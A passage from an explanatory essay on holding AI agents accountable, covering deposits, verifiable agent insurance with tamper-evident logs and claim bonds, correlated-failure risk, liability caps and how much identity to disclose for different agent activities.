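A puts down a deposit of €3,000 and tops it up every month.

| What happens in the month | Harm | The deposit pays | Victims are left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary mistakes | €2,000 | €2,000 | No loss |
| 30 ordinary mistakes | €6,000 | €3,000 | A loss of €3,000 |
| One ruined group booking | €50,000 | €3,000 | A loss of €47,000 |

Somebody also has to decide which claims are valid, and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate this. An agent's provider makes a promise that software can check, such as "no payments above €150", and locks up money to back it. The agent's actions go into a log that the provider can't alter unnoticed. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a small bond. An independent verifier checks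 the log, and the user gets paid if the claim is valid. The user also wins if the provider doesn't produce the log within three days, so the provider can't avoid a payout by withholding it.

On three sets of test tasks, the system caught 63.6% of the runs in which an agent had broken a rule. This rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions in a more structured form. The improved version wrongly flagged 7.4% of runs. If the 79.8% rate held for A's bookings, about eight of the ten victims in an average month could get their money.

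The false alarms could attract fraud. A customer who made a bogus claim for €200 would have a 7.4% chance of winning, worth €14.80 on average. A bond of about €16, lost if the claim failed, would cancel out that gain. But the bond wouldn't deter a customer who could predict the verifier's mistakes and file only when the verifier would be wrong.

Deposits are hardest on small operators. If Asha ran her own agent and it made ten bookings a month with the same error rate, the expected harm would be €20 a month. But a single mistake would cost €200, so her deposit would have to be ten times the expected monthly harm, compared with one and a half times for A. Insurance would suit her better. If a thousand operators like her each paid €25 a month, an insurer would collect €25,000 to cover expected claims of €20,000.

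That works only if the mistakes are independent. If a faulty model update made 10% of everyone's bookings go wrong in the same month, claims would reach €200,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes the same problem in insurance against cyberattacks, where losses tend to occur together and insurers have little past data for setting prices.

In the insurance scheme proposed by *The Agent Economy* (2026), the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the agent's sponsor. The insurer therefore also has to know who the sponsor is. It would become another trusted party that keeps names confidential, with the advantage that it has a financial reason to check them carefully.

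Neither deposits nor insurance can cover every harm:

- Money doesn't restore a life, a leaked medical record or a ruined reputation.
- A large attack can cause far more damage than any deposit would cover.
- Software can check whether a payment exceeded €150, but a court has to decide whether a post was defamatory.
- In the design by Hua and colleagues, only a registered party to the agent's session can claim. Rui never dealt with Quill, so he would get nothing.
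- A criminal running an open-weight model at home won't pay a deposit unless a website requires one.

Ordinary contracts also leave gaps. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers limited the companies' liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a limit, a business that paid €20 a month could recover at most €240, less than the price of two hotel nights booked for the wrong weekend.

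### Who should know the name, and when?

The right arrangement depends on how much damage an action could do and on whom the operator has reason to fear.

| Activity | What the other party should learn | Who should hold the name | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes browsing, such as comparing hotel prices | At most, that the agent is within its request limit | Nobody | Anonymous tokens |
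| Public speech, such as reviews and political posts | That a machine wrote the post, and a pseudonym to complain to | Nobody by law; an opener, if the site and the operator choose to use one | Forwarded complaints, removal of posts, personhood credentials |
| Payments | That the user approved the purchase and the money is good | The user's bank, which has it already | Spending caps, confirmation, refunds, deposits |
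| High-risk actions, such as operating a power grid or moving a company's savings | The operator's verified name, before the agent acts | The other party and the regulator | Human approval, insurance |

Speech is the hardest case. A compulsory opener would have helped Rui, but it would also give every future government a way to identify its critics. Political speech should not require one, even though some victims of defamation will then get no remedy. Fake reviews do most of their damage through volume, so a limit on accounts per person would reduce the harm without exposing anyone's name.

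The argument for privacy is weakest for high-risk actions, because the operators are mostly companies whose names are usually already public, and no deposit would cover the damage from a blackout.

One agent can do several of these things within a minute, so a website should require proof when the agent acts rather than when it arrives. Asha's assistant could compare prices at fifty hotels using only anonymous tokens. It would show proof of her permission and a means of payment only to the hotel it booked, and she could give her name at the front desk.
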